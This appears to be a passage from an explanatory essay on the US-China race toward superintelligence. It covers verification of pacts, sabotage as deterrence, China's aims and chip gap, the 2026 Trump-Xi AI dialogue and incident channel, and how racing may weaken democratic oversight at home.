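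Other examples show how easily a government can overestimate its rival in an arms race. The United States began its atomic bomb project out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but in 1961 satellite pictures helped to show that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States.

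Whether inspectors could verify a pact on superintelligence depends on how easily they could recognise a forbidden project and how many other secrets they would see while looking. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect such a project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can spot, and to be distinct from most civilian AI. That distinction now looks doubtful. The companies closest to superintelligence train commercial models in the largest data centres, so an inspector would have to see the training itself to know what it was for.

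Even a selfish state might prefer a pact that is hard to verify to no pact. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the government considers as bad as losing control, so it decides to build. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5% would reverse that decision, even though China might still cheat.

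### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that is about to lose a decisive race has reason to stop its rival by force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for an American project to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given how many people and how much electricity it would need. Or China might believe it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Good security makes the problem worse, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack the project.

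Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, tried to turn this danger into a source of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this, they argued, none will make the attempt. They called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

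The comparison with the Cold War is imperfect. Each side then threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everyone would have noticed. With AI, a government would have to attack a project that had not yet harmed anybody, and decide for itself when the project had gone too far.

A state would need to find a forbidden project before it could decide whether to bomb it. Suppose intelligence services watch 1,000 large data centres, of which 20 hide such a project. If they correctly flag 90% of the 20 and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will flag 18 sites that hide a project and 49 that don't. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged sites would be false alarms, so it would be reckless to bomb on a warning alone. Better algorithms and chips will also make huge data centres less necessary, so this kind of deterrence would get harder over time.

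Red lines are also hard to draw for AI, because it improves a little with every model, whereas a nuclear test is a clear event. If a government attacks early, it may start a war over an ordinary product, and if it waits, it may be too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat of attack works only if rivals already believe in it. They also worry that if projects become well protected against hackers and spies, missiles will be the only threat left. A government might then fire them at a nuclear power because it wrongly believed that a building there held a secret project.

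States have been cautious about such attacks. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government went ahead. States have been more willing to risk cyberattacks. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued its nuclear program. Going by these cases, covert sabotage of AI projects is likely but would mostly cause delays. Open attack is less likely, although if a rival were about to gain a decisive advantage, the stakes would be higher than in 1964.

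### Whether China is racing, and how far behind it is

China competes in AI, but it is less clear whether its government is trying to build AGI first. In its 2017 national plan, the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and the head of Alibaba has announced that his company is aiming for superintelligence.

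In 2025, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support in Chinese officials' statements or China's spending for the view that China was racing for AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him and add other evidence against it, such as researchers still moving between countries and companies still publishing their models for anyone to use. The evidence from published models has weakened, because by May 2026 Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also describes a highly motivated Communist Party that has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. That investment is consistent with wanting the best AI, but also with wanting a strong industry that the United States can't cut off from its suppliers.

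The American lead is large in chips and much smaller in models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It estimates that the best American models are "at least several months" ahead, but calls such estimates uncertain. It attributes the smaller lead in models to chip smuggling, computers rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In one smuggling case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

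Stricter enforcement would widen the lead in models if Anthropic is right. It would achieve less if the models are close mainly because followers can always learn from leaders, and in that case a decisive advantage is further away than the racers think. Anthropic competes commercially with the Chinese laboratories, so its estimate needs independent checking.

A state can also gain from AI without having the best model. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, China's models are still slightly weaker than America's, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and army.

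### Who gains from talk of a race

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Less than two months later, Wang published a paper with Hendrycks and Schmidt that warned against a bid for AI dominance. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance in AI the technology's greatest single risk. OpenAI has used the race to argue against rules on the use of copyrighted material.

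These companies have something to gain, but they don't all want the same thing. Anthropic asks for both regulation and a lead over China, arguing that a close race makes companies careless and governments reluctant to regulate. Nvidia would earn more if the government let it sell better chips to China. A self-interested argument can still be true, so it is more useful to ask how much safety rules would slow down those who follow them in a race.

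Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the safety rules under discussion at perhaps 1% to 2%, while America's advantage in computing power is about ten to one. A 2% loss would reduce that advantage to 9.8 to one. This is one writer's rough estimate, but the cost would have to be many times higher for such rules to decide the race. A long American pause could decide it, which is why most advocates of a pause want China to pause too.

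### The American-Chinese dialogue

Chinese officials say countries should develop and control AI together. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, according to the state news agency Xinhua. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These statements are consistent with a real concern about safety, but they also serve China's interest in ending foreign restrictions on its chip supply.

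In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), carrying Xinhua's report, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's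 *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

Experts expect the warning channel to cover cases such as an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country or accidentally shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The closest precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It made misunderstandings less likely but did not limit either side's weapons.

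Before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He added they should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 16 November the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and China threatened countermeasures.

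Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement Bessent described goes beyond one from 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involved" are vague, and neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards for AI but "didn't get into definitions", according to a Romanian report of the interview,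 *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a breakthrough. The two leaders had opened a way to talk about accidents but had not agreed to slow development. They were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

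Anthropic thinks China will negotiate more seriously once the United States has a large lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, partly supports this view. He told a panel that talks are harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The history of nuclear arms control is evidence against this view. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

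### What racing does to democracy at home

The second premise of the case for racing is that a decisive advantage would be safer in American hands. Katzke and Futerman would also prefer a liberal democracy to have it. But the few people in control of such an AI would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, which raises the danger of the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought described. Amodei himself ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments.

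A race makes these few people harder to supervise. They have to work fast, and to keep secrets so that the rival can't copy them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent about $2 billion, and only a few members of Congress knew what it was for. Harry Truman learned its full purpose only after he became president. During the Cold War, presidents went to war without a formal declaration by Congress, and from Truman onwards they kept sole authority to order a nuclear strike. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee revealed that the FBI and CIA had spied on American citizens for years in the name of security.

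Still, the United States remained a democracy throughout the Cold War. Aaron Friedberg argued in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that Americans' distrust of central power kept the conflict from turning their country into a militarized state. The rivalry even helped some citizens. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), Mary Dudziak showed that the government supported desegregation partly because segregation embarrassed it abroad. Advocates of the AI race can fairly say that American democracy survived one long contest with a dictatorship and can survive another.

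However, Cold War presidents depended on people to fight their wars. The Vietnam War became harder to continue as young men resisted the draft. AI could remove that dependence for elected leaders, just as Anthropic fears it will remove dictators' need for human enforcers.

Amodei also worries that legislatures are too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. If he is right, a faster AI race will leave more decisions to the executive and the companies, which can decide in time.

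Talks with China could help with one part of this problem. Triolo told VOA that before either government can warn the other about an AI accident, it must require its own companies to report serious incidents. The American government would then know more about what its AI companies were doing, but Congress and the public would learn this only if the law required the government to tell them.
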